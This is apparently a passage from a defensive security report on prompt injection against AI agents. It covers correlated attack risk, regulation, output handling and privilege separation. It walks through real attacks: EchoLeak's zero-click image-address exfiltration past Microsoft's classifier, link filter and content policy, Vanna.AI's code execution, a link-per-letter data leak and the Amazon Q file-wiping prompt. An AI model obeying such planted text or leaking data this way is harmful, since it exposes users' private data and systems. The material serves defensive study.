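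The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, if 100 shops had similar assistants, attacks might never work at 99 of them, because of some detail in each shop's setup, and work 20% of the time at the last one. The average rate would still be 0.2%, but fifteen attempts on a shop picked at random would succeed at least once only about 1% of the time, because extra attempts would achieve nothing at 99 of the shops.

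This is good news for most of the shops. If each receives 1,000 hostile emails in a year, 99 shops lose nothing and the other suffers 200 successful attacks. The average is still two per shop, and no shop knows in advance whether it will be the unlucky one, so each shop's expected loss hasn't changed. But that expected loss now comes from a small chance of a disaster. With the $50 cap, the unlucky shop loses $10,000. Without the cap, it could lose $50 million if it had that much.

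There are other reasons real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from his failures may be more dangerous on his hundredth attempt than on his first, but those failures also make him easier to notice. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

### One attack, many copies

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its output, so a text that fools one copy will probably fool others that do a similar job. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes and gains control of every assistant that summarises it. That is the extreme case, because models choose words partly at random and companies give their assistants different instructions and tools. The same attack can also work on different models, as the ones in the Gray Swan benchmark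 do.

Suppose a software company runs assistants for 1,000 clients. If the assistants failed independently, at 0.2% each, one round of hostile emails would compromise about two of them, which the company's staff could handle. If they shared a weakness, 499 rounds might do nothing and the 500th might compromise all 1,000 in an afternoon. The average would still be two per round, but the staff could not reverse a thousand payments at once. Before the 500th round, a client that looked only at its own record would have seen no incidents and concluded that it was safe.

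Repairs spread in the same way, which partly makes up for this. A developer that learns of the attack can update the model or a filter for all its customers within days, whereas a bank has to train each teller to recognise a new fraud. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices the attack and how much damage it can do before then.

### People can be fooled too

Companies employ clerks even though fraudsters trick them into paying false invoices and criminals bribe them. Companies don't demand proof that people can't be fooled before hiring them, and deployers arguably shouldn't hold a model to a higher standard.

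Part of the answer is scale and speed. A fraudster has to work on clerks one at a time, and each call takes effort and might get him reported. Emailing another thousand assistants takes almost no extra effort. A clerk who spent five minutes on each $50 refund would need an eight-hour day to pay out $4,800, and a colleague might ask what was going on. The assistant that pays out all weekend reaches that sum in 16 minutes.

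Clerks also differ from one another more than copies of a model do. A story that convinces one clerk may seem absurd to another, who may warn the rest. A clerk who takes a bribe also risks dismissal and prison. The threat of punishment keeps many people honest, but it doesn't deter a model from following planted text.

When a model obeys an attacker, the responsibility falls on whoever deployed it. For *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, Constantin (2026) interviewed Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks a system for controlling agents. McNeil said that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection, although promising more would have made his product easier to sell. He said his company therefore designs the product on the assumption that an injection will get through. Administrators choose each agent's tools and data, and a bank can require a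 named person to approve important steps.

These replies show that a model's failures can be larger and more concentrated than a clerk's, but not that a model is easier to fool. If ordinary software caps the total loss, even a thousand simultaneous attacks can't exceed that cap, and a low attack success rate may be all that a company needs. An assistant that accepts one forged request in 500 could well be better than a tired clerk. The shop can find out by sending the same forged requests to both.

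The comparison with employees supports letting models do work where the possible losses are limited. It doesn't support giving them unlimited powers, because companies don't give employees unlimited powers either. The customer service worker in OpenAI's comparison has a cap on what she can refund, and large payments often need a second signature.

### When to use the average and when the worst case

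Expected loss is the right standard when losses are small compared with what the deployer can afford, the deployer pays for them, and they are frequent enough to measure. Shops treat shoplifting this way. For the capped assistant, even a year with ten times the usual number of successful attacks would cost only $1,000.

Average losses are a misleading guide to the uncapped assistant because a bankrupt shop can't make up its losses in later years. Suppose the assistant saves the shop $600,000 a year, so it looks profitable after $500,000 in expected losses. Suppose too that the shop can survive attack losses of up to $1 million in a year, counting everything it has and earns, and that five successful attacks would bankrupt it. If attacks are independent and an average of two succeed each year, the shop has about a 5% chance of bankruptcy each year and roughly a 40% chance over ten years. But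 attacks on copies of one model are not independent, so the real risk could be quite different.

The worst case is also the better guide when harm is irreversible or falls on people who never agreed to the risk. If a company saves $600,000 by exposing its customers' medical records to a small chance of theft, it benefits only because the customers would bear the harm. Willison (2026) thinks training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying systems in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. He was responding to a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

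But a deployer who considers the worst case without comparing it to the alternative will rule out too much. If the shop doesn't let the assistant pay suppliers, a clerk will pay them, and a fraudster can trick the clerk into paying $250,000 too. A deployer should compare the worst case with the assistant to the worst case without it, including how many losses could occur at once. It makes sense to use the worst case first, to decide which powers a model may have, and then use expected loss to decide whether the application is worth running with those powers.

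### What safety engineers and regulators ask

Safety engineers have long had to decide how much risk to accept from machines that will sometimes fail. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits and others as too small to need further work. An operator may run the risks in between if it has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The regulator's rough upper limit on the yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them.

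Two parts of this transfer well to language models. The stricter limit for the public is a reason to ask who bears the harm, and under ALARP a deployer can't refuse to reduce a risk just because it is already fairly low. A shop that could remove nearly all of a $500,000 expected loss for $10,000 has to do so, however good its model is. The numerical limits transfer badly because a model's failure rate is harder to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from thousands of similar valves, but a model may fail more often once an attacker finds a way to profit from its failures.

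In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a technical specification (TS 104 223) with 13 principles. A revised version, EN 304 223, became a European Standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

Much of the new version resembles the six-step test. ETSI requires organisations to assess the security risks when deciding whether to create a system. They may give it only the permissions it needs to function, and they should be able to restore a known good state after an attack. A developer that can't resolve a threat has to tell the deployer, who has to tell the users. Since no developer can fully resolve prompt injection, that duty should apply to almost every agent that reads outsiders' text. ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems will remain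 riskier than other systems even with controls.

However, it sets no limit on the remaining risk. Deployers choose their controls based on cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". That works for the shop's refund money, but a company's tolerance for risk is a poor guide to how much risk it should take with its customers' privacy.

The EU's AI Act will impose legal requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A model that scores job applicants' CVs would normally count, but the shop's refund assistant probably wouldn't. The security rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave.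 The security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

The rule doesn't mention prompt injection, but an applicant who hides instructions in a CV seems to fit its description. It is less clear whether the system's own user counts as a third party when he jailbreaks it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

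A separate rule on risk management covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which would presumably include jailbreaks. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then control the ones they can't eliminate. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't define what makes a risk acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe’s proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original version of this requirement unworkable and argued for judging risks by reasonableness and by costs and benefits. The final article covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information. It also requires tests against probabilistic thresholds set in advance. When attackers adapt,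 meeting such a threshold is informative only if the test uses a comparably strong attacker, as the jump from 2.7% to 91% showed.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore start using a CV-scoring model in November 2027 and not have to meet the Act's requirement to resist a hostile CV unless the model's design changed significantly.

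## What does it take to treat a model's output as untrusted input?

The harm a hijacked model's output can do depends on what receives it. Suppose an attacker gets a shop's AI assistant to write a database command that deletes every order. The command does nothing if a clerk reads it in a text file, but it deletes the orders if a program passes it to the database. So whatever receives a model's output should handle it as if an attacker had typed it.

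OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which covers failures to treat a model's output as untrusted. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a deployer who passes the output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to the system that receives it. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and validating what it sends.

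Most of these flaws are of a kind that existed before AI models. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, compares many of them to second-order SQL injection, in which hostile text reaches the database through another component. MITRE discourages analysts from using the entry to classify real flaws, because the root cause is often a familiar weakness with its own entry. Deployers can therefore use the remedies that already exist for those weaknesses.

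### Web pages

A web page mixes text with tags that control what the browser does, and one kind of tag makes the browser run a script. Suppose the shop's clerks review the assistant's drafts on a web page that inserts each draft unchanged. In an attack called cross-site scripting, an attacker could get the assistant to write a script, which would then run in a clerk's browser with the clerk's login. The page can prevent this by escaping the draft, which means substituting a display code for each character that could begin a tag. The browser then shows the script instead of running it. Each system that receives the assistant's output needs its own kind of escaping, because the characters with special meaning in a web page differ from those in a database query.

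Links and images are harder to handle, because deployers often want them. A web address can carry data, since the browser sends what follows the domain name to the server. If an attacker gets a model to write an address on his server with private data at the end, a link to that address leaks the data when the user clicks it. An image leaks it without a click, because browsers normally load images automatically.

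The usual remedy is an allowlist of approved domains. The software that displays the reply removes or blocks every other address. GCVE's *CWE-1426* page lists a flaw in the workplace chat program Mattermost, whose AI plugin did not restrict which domains the model's output could make it contact. A user could exploit this to extract data from servers that only the victim could reach.

### EchoLeak

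EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. The security firm Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. The public record, CVE-2025-32711, followed in June. The copy in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes the flaw in one sentence, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation.

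Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public sources without reproducing it:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an image address that ends with private data.
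4. The program that displays the reply fetches the image, which sends the data to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The email also contains an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee may see nothing unusual except a broken image.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier looked for injections, but the email was worded like a request to its human reader and got through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it missed one way of writing them. The third safeguard was a content security policy, which limits the domains a browser may load content from. It would have blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, and the attack used that service as a relay.

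The program that displayed the reply should have fetched an address written by the model only if it led to a place that could not pass data on. By then the classifier and the model had already failed, as a deployer should expect them to sometimes. The display program could have applied this rule without judging anyone's intentions. An assistant for office documents is nearly as useful without images from strangers' servers.

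Reddy and Gujral similarly expect strict content policies and address allowlists to stop the automatic leak, but they don't expect the same of tags that separate trusted from untrusted text in the prompt. They based this on analysis, not tests.

The link filter and the content policy were both deterministic safeguards, and both failed. Ordinary software enforces its rules exactly as written, including any gaps. Programmers can usually close a gap for good once they find it, which is harder with a model because a new wording may get past it. Even so, companies keep leaving such gaps. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another flaw through which Copilot could leak information, CVE-2025-59252, which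 GCVE (2025) lists as a command injection.

### Databases and code

A parameterised query is enough if the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name, but not if the model writes the whole query. OWASP gives the example of a chat feature that turns a user's request into a query deleting every table. The deployer can instead write the queries in advance and let the model choose one and fill in the values, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. If users need more freedom, the model's queries can run under a database account that can read only the permitted records and change nothing.

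Code is more dangerous because it can do anything the computer allows. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), by the software security company JFrog, examines Vanna.AI, a software library that lets people question a database in plain English. For each question, the model wrote a database query and the library ran it. The library then sent the question and the query back to the model, asked for Python code to chart the results, and ran whatever code came back. JFrog had expected to find a security flaw in the database queries but found one in the charting step.

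Anyone who could ask the library a question could therefore run their own code on the machine behind it. NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, notes that the chart feature was on by default. A second researcher independently found the same flaw, and Vulners' *CVE-2024-5826 Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna* lists the root cause as the lack of a sandbox.

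A sandbox is a restricted environment in which code can't reach the rest of the machine. For charts, it should contain only the data to be drawn and have no network access, or hostile code could send the data out from inside the sandbox. Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog's report with a guide to hardening the library, but this protects only the deployers who read it. Another design avoids running the model's code by having the model pick a chart type and columns from fixed lists, which the library then uses to draw the chart. Users can't make unusual charts this way, but many wouldn't miss them.

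Some developers inspect the model's output for dangerous content instead, and this is easy to get wrong. *TaintP2X*, a 2026 paper by He, Wang and colleagues, describes two checks that failed because they were based on how the text was written rather than on what the receiving software would do with it. An add-on for the visual programming tool ComfyUI rejected code that used any function on a list of forbidden ones. The researchers got a model to write code that used a function missing from the list, and the code created a file on the host computer. The coding tool gpt-engineer checked that each file path began with the project's folder, but a path can begin there and then lead back out. The tool should have resolved each path to its final location before checking it.

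### Finding the gaps in existing programs

TaintP2X (He et al.) looks for such gaps using taint analysis, an established method of finding security flaws in code. The analysis marks untrusted data where it enters a program and follows it through variables and functions. If the data reaches a dangerous operation without an adequate check, the tool reports the path. TaintP2X starts from the model's output, whereas conventional tools start from user input.

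TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws. The researchers then ran it on 4,772 fairly popular open-source projects that call a model and contain sensitive operations. It reported 101 dangerous paths in 75 projects, and 74 of those paths ended in running code or commands. The researchers sent 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 by the time of publication.

Those 75 projects are only 1.6% of the total, but the true share could be higher, since the tool missed eight of the known flaws and reads only Python. A clean result from such a tool therefore doesn't show that a program handles output safely. In one evaluation, 36 of the tool's 114 warnings were false alarms. The tool also analyzes code without running it. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes following tainted text while an agent runs, but had not yet built this.

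One difficulty is that some inputs to a model leave no trace in its output. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a tool called PRISM that first classifies how each input affects the output. They tested it on 353 pairs, each made up of a model input and a dangerous operation elsewhere in the same program. A tool that treats every input as affecting the output would catch every real danger, but only 31% of its warnings would be right. PRISM's best version caught 94% of the dangers, and 73% of its warnings were right.

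Xu and colleagues also tried to reproduce prompt injection flaws that the developers of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, had fixed. Six could be exploited in the older code with the two models they tried, and the models' safety training blocked attacks on the rest. Without the fixes, a deployer would have had to hope that no new wording or change of model would make the others exploitable.

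A defence can also address the model instead of the receiver. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) uses tool descriptions as an additional defence for programs that offer tools to models through a common standard. This may well reduce successful attacks. But under worst-case compliance the model ignores the description, so the tool still needs its own checks.

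### Other models and memory

If another model receives the output, escaping doesn't help, because models don't separate instructions from data. A hijacked model that can send free text to a second model may hijack that one too. The remedy is to pass on output only in formats that have no room for an instruction.

Suppose the shop uses one model to read complaints and another to pay refunds. Ordinary software lets the first model answer only yes or no to whether a parcel arrived broken. A hostile email can then get its sender one undeserved refund. If the first model can also add a note in free text, the attacker can use it to tell the second model to refund every order he has ever placed.

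Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks this model into saying yes, and the agent will then email the file to the accountants, but the attacker could get a file to them just as well by writing an invoice.

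Software has to enforce the format, because a hijacked model can ignore a prompt that asks for a yes or a no. The format also has to exclude free text everywhere. Vanna's database rejected anything that wasn't a valid query, which stopped JFrog's first, crude attempt. But a valid query can contain any sentence in quotation marks, and the library passed that sentence on to the prompt for the chart. JSON, a common format for structured data, has the same weakness if one of its fields accepts arbitrary text.

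When an assistant saves notes for later sessions, its output becomes its own input. An email it read in March can then influence a payment in June, even after the user has deleted the email. To limit this risk, the assistant can save fixed fields, such as a preferred language chosen from a list, and software can record where each entry came from. If the notes contain prose that the model wrote after reading untrusted text, every later session that loads them should be treated as exposed to that text too.

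### How much a field can leak

A fixed format also limits how much private data a hijacked model can send out. If a field has N possible values and the attacker sees n answers, they can carry at most

n × log₂ N

bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A 16-digit card number is one of 10^16 possibilities, or about 53.2 bits, so leaking it takes at least 54 yes-or-no answers.

| Field | Most it can carry per answer | Answers needed to leak a 16-digit number |
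| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 54 |
| One of eight categories | 3 bits | 18 |
| Whole number from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | 8 |
| 200 characters of ordinary text | 1,314 bits | 1, with room for 23 more |
| Web address with 2,000 free characters | 12,000 bits | 1, with room for 224 more |

The text row assumes 95 possible characters and the address row assumes 64. EchoLeak was serious because a single image address can hold more than 300 words of somebody's email, as the last row shows.

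These figures are upper limits, since the attacker has to see the answers and the model has to have the secret in its prompt. But even with a small field, an attacker who can send the shop 54 emails and see whether each gets a yes could recover the number by asking about a different part of it each time. Limiting how many answers an attacker can see therefore matters as much as shrinking the field. Software should also hide error messages from outsiders, since an answer that can be yes, no or an error has three possible values and carries almost 1.6 bits.

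Xu and colleagues' test gives some idea of how much the output format matters in real programs. Reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled an input could get content of his choosing through the model to the dangerous operation. They judged that he could in 7 of 8 cases where the model turned the input into commands, 52 of 61 where it wrote code, 23 of 54 where it produced JSON, and 4 of 20 where it answered yes or no. As one would expect, the rate was lower for the more restricted formats, but the samples are small and many inputs affected the output in more than one way, so these aren't clean comparisons of one format with another.

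### People, and answers that are false

The final recipient of a model's output is often a person, and a hijacked model can show them a link to a fake login page or a convincing reason to pay someone. The software around the model can display the real address behind each link and list the sources that went into a reply. It should compile that list from its own record of what it put in the prompt, because a hijacked model can leave a source out, as instructions in the EchoLeak email told Copilot to do.

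None of this ensures that an answer is true. Suppose a fraudster emails a company, posing as one of its suppliers, and gives a new bank account for future payments. The model extracts the account number. It has the right number of digits, a parameterised query stores it safely, and the web page escapes it correctly before showing it to a clerk. The company then pays the fraudster, even though every receiver followed the rule.

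OWASP calls this problem overreliance and treats it separately from improper output handling. The remedy is to check the answer against something the attacker could not have written, such as the account number already on file, or to confirm it by calling a number the company has used before. If no such check is possible, the answer is no more trustworthy than the email it came from.

Restricting the output's format doesn't limit the harm a wrong answer can do, either. A hijacked model that can only answer yes or no leaks at most one bit per answer, but a single wrong yes could release $250,000 to a supplier. An answer can also do harm when no program acts on it. In Xu and colleagues' test, none of the 11 inputs that the model summarised could reach a dangerous operation, but a manager who reads a false summary of a contract may still sign the contract.

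## Which privileges may a model keep after it has read untrusted text?

Once a model has read text that an attacker could have written, it should keep only the privileges that the deployer would be willing to give the attacker. An assistant that reads strangers' email would therefore keep very few privileges. Much of the research is about how to follow this principle without making the agent useless.

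### Least privilege and privilege separation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage that accidents and attacks can do. For example, a program that only prints invoices should be able to read them but not delete them, so that a bug in it can't destroy the records.

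This is harder when one program needs a dangerous permission and also handles input from strangers. OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, needs the server's private key, which only root, the account with full control of the machine, can read. The whole program therefore used to run as root, including the code that handled messages from people who hadn't logged in yet. One bug in that code could give a stranger control of the machine.

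The solution was privilege separation, which *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes as letting parts of a program run with different privileges. In OpenSSH, a worker process with few privileges communicates with the stranger, while a small monitor process keeps the root privileges. The worker can request only operations on a fixed list from the monitor, and some of them only once or only at a certain stage. For example, it can have the monitor sign something with the server's key, but it can't read the key. Lecture notes from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, tell students to assume that an attacker controls the worker, which amounts to applying worst-case compliance to ordinary code.

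A deployer can treat a language model like the OpenSSH worker, but an agent's privileges have to change while it works. OpenSSH's programmers could write one list of permitted requests because OpenSSH always does the same job. An agent's job depends on what its user asks for, and the risk changes whenever the agent reads something new.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company wouldn't let an outsider use its privileged tools, so it shouldn't let a model use them while the model is processing an outsider's email.

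Suppose an employee called Maria has an assistant that can search her mailbox, read company files, edit her calendar and send email. It can do all of this as long as it has read only her request. When it opens an email from a stranger, it should lose the privileges the stranger doesn't have, such as searching the mailbox and reading the files. It can still write Maria a summary, because a stranger can already send her text. If the email is instead from her colleague Priya, who may read the project folder and book time in Maria's calendar, the assistant can keep those two privileges. After reading both emails, it should keep only the privileges that Priya and the stranger both have, because either of them could be controlling it.

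The software has to identify correctly who wrote the text. If a stranger forges Priya's address, the assistant will keep Priya's privileges while following the stranger's instructions. The same happens if Priya forwards the stranger's message and the software treats all of it as hers.

The rule also has a gap if a deployer applies it literally. Anyone can send email, so the assistant would keep that privilege after reading a stranger's message. If it had read the company's budget earlier in the session, the stranger could get it to email him the budget. Revoking its access to the file then wouldn't help, because the budget is already in the prompt. The deployer therefore has to track which secrets the model has read as well as whose instructions it has read.

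### Two checklists

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. One of his examples is GitHub's official server for connecting agents to its site, where programmers store code. An agent using this server could read problem reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish that code in proposed changes.

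Willison advises removing one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he says the system's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful. He approves of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, although a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong.

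Developers can easily miss a way for data to leak. Claude's chat product could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet and text telling the model to spell out its user's name by following the links. He read the name from the sequence of requests to his site, and got the user's home city and employer the same way, before Anthropic stopped the product from following links on pages it had opened.

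It is not yet clear that the best models resist attacks well enough for a deployer to leave all their privileges in place. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, all 720 attempted attacks on its coding agent failed. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so by the rule of three the true success rate could still be about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts the defence could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper program.

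Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, so an agent with no way to send data out would pass his checklist but could still delete a user's files. In July 2025, a hacker inserted a prompt into a public release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer Wiping Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt told the assistant to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that a formatting error stopped the attack. The hacker had put the prompt into the product's own code, but the same words on a web page could hijack an agent that reads it.

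Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta adapted the idea from the trifecta and from a rule for programmers of the Chromium browser. That rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, lets code combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

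Meta applies its rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant can read email only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends (B and C). It can work in a test environment with no real data (A and C). Or it can read all email but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). The third version seems the most useful. The first is weaker than it appears because a close friend can forward a hostile message.

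An agent can also switch from A and C to A and B during a session. For example, it might search the web first and then open internal files, provided that software permanently turns off its outside communication in between.

The table applies both checklists to four invented agents.

| Agent | Does it have the trifecta? | Does the Rule of Two require supervision? | Harm a hijacker could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
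| Reads strangers' email, searches the mailbox, emails anyone | Yes | Yes | Steal private email |
| Reads web pages, can delete private files, can't send data out | No | Yes | Delete the files |
| Reads web pages, has no private data, fills in forms on any website | No | No | Send spam or place false orders |
| Reads all of Maria's email and can only show her a summary | No | No | Mislead Maria |

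The agent that fills in forms closely resembles one that Meta presents as an acceptable design. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called Meta's Rule of Two the best practical advice available. He soon objected in a Hacker News comment, posting as simonw, that its diagram marks as safe the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state, which can do harm without any private data. Meta could answer that any system worth protecting counts as sensitive, but this protects only the deployer's systems, not the people who receive the spam, who are somebody else's customers. Meta does say that following the rule isn't enough to prevent spam or misinformation.

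The checklists are a quick way to reject a dangerous design, but passing them doesn't make a design safe. They are also crude because they treat a session as a single unit. Once the agent reads one email from a stranger, the checklists restrict everything it does afterwards, even actions unrelated to the email.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks each piece of data separately. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply this old idea from computer security in FIDES, an agent they built at Microsoft.

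Software attaches a label with two parts to everything the agent handles. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter version of each part. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who could read both sources may read the result:

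{Maria, Priya, Tom} ∩ {Maria, Priya, supplier} = {Maria, Priya}.

The integrity part can instead list everyone who might have written the data. When the agent combines data from two sources, the new list includes everyone on either source's list. A deployer could enforce Willison and Bista's rule by allowing the agent to do only what everyone on the list may do.

A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because software can't determine which words influenced the answer. If Maria asks her assistant to check a supplier's latest email against the project budget and send Priya a summary, the summary gets the combined label of Maria's request, the email and the budget.

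| What the model reads | Label of that text | Combined label of everything read so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| The budget | Trusted; Maria, Priya, Tom | Trusted; Maria, Priya, Tom |
| The supplier's email | Untrusted; Maria, Priya, supplier | Untrusted; Maria, Priya |

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a potentially harmful action only if everything that led to it is trusted. The permitted-flow policy lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

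Suppose the supplier's email contains hidden instructions to send the budget to the supplier, and the model obeys. Both policies block the message even if the software doesn't detect the attack, because the request came from an untrusted context and the supplier isn't on the combined list of readers.

But the trusted-action policy also blocks the summary that Maria asked for, since the model wrote it after reading the supplier's email. The permitted-flow policy alone would let the summary through, because Priya may read both sources. A hijacked model could then send Priya a false summary, but it couldn't send the budget to anyone outside the company. A deployer who fears leaks more than false messages might accept that.

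Even with both policies, some information can leak. If the agent emails the legal department only when a contract contains a certain clause, anyone who can see that an email went out learns something about the contract. FIDES controls the data in each message but not what the agent's choice of actions reveals. Costa and colleagues think preventing this kind of leak would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use hardly any tools whose effects outsiders can see.

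### When everything becomes untrusted

The blocked summary shows the main difficulty with labels. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes for the rest of the session is labeled untrusted, so an agent used mainly to read email soon can't do anything else.

FIDES deals with this mainly by hiding data from the planner, the model that decides which tools to use. Maria's task then goes like this:

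1. The planner asks for the budget and the email. The software stores both and gives the planner only two names, `budget` and `email`. The planner has still read only Maria's request, so its context is trusted.
2. The planner sends both names to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for a summary. The software stores the result as `summary` and labels it untrusted, for Maria and Priya to read.
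3. The planner asks to send `summary` to Priya. The decision to send and the choice of recipient are trusted, because they depend only on Maria's request. The policy allows the text of a message to be untrusted, and Priya may read it, so the software sends it.

The supplier can still trick the second model into writing a false or empty summary, but he can't change the recipient or add another action. This two-model arrangement is among the design patterns described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

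Hiding works only if the planner can choose its actions without knowing what the data contains. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to check her email for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. The planner has to learn whether there is a request. FIDES can have the second model answer only yes or no, and a policy can let the planner act on that answer even though it comes from untrusted text. Treating untrusted data as trusted in this way is called endorsement, and relaxing the limits on who may read data is called declassification. If there is a request, the second model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them.

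An attacker can still choose the answer. That seems fine for a calendar, where the worst outcome is a false appointment, but not for a large payment.

Some researchers try to slow the spread of labels instead. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which messages influenced an answer and has the model write it again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels.

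### How well FIDES worked

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Attackers planted instructions in the data the agent would read. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 succeeded against FIDES without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks.

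FIDES hides data so that the agent can finish more tasks under the same policies. Hiding data wasn't what made FIDES secure, since the ordinary agent with policy checks also stopped every attack. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
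| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 percentage points of the loss. The travel results are an exception because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. GPT-4o also had trouble using the hidden data. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and it beat the ordinary agent with checks by an average of 16 percentage points. Today's models would presumably do better still.

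However, a better model won't help with tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An agent that refuses to take instructions from files can't do these tasks, however it is designed. The user has to vouch for the file or do the task some other way.

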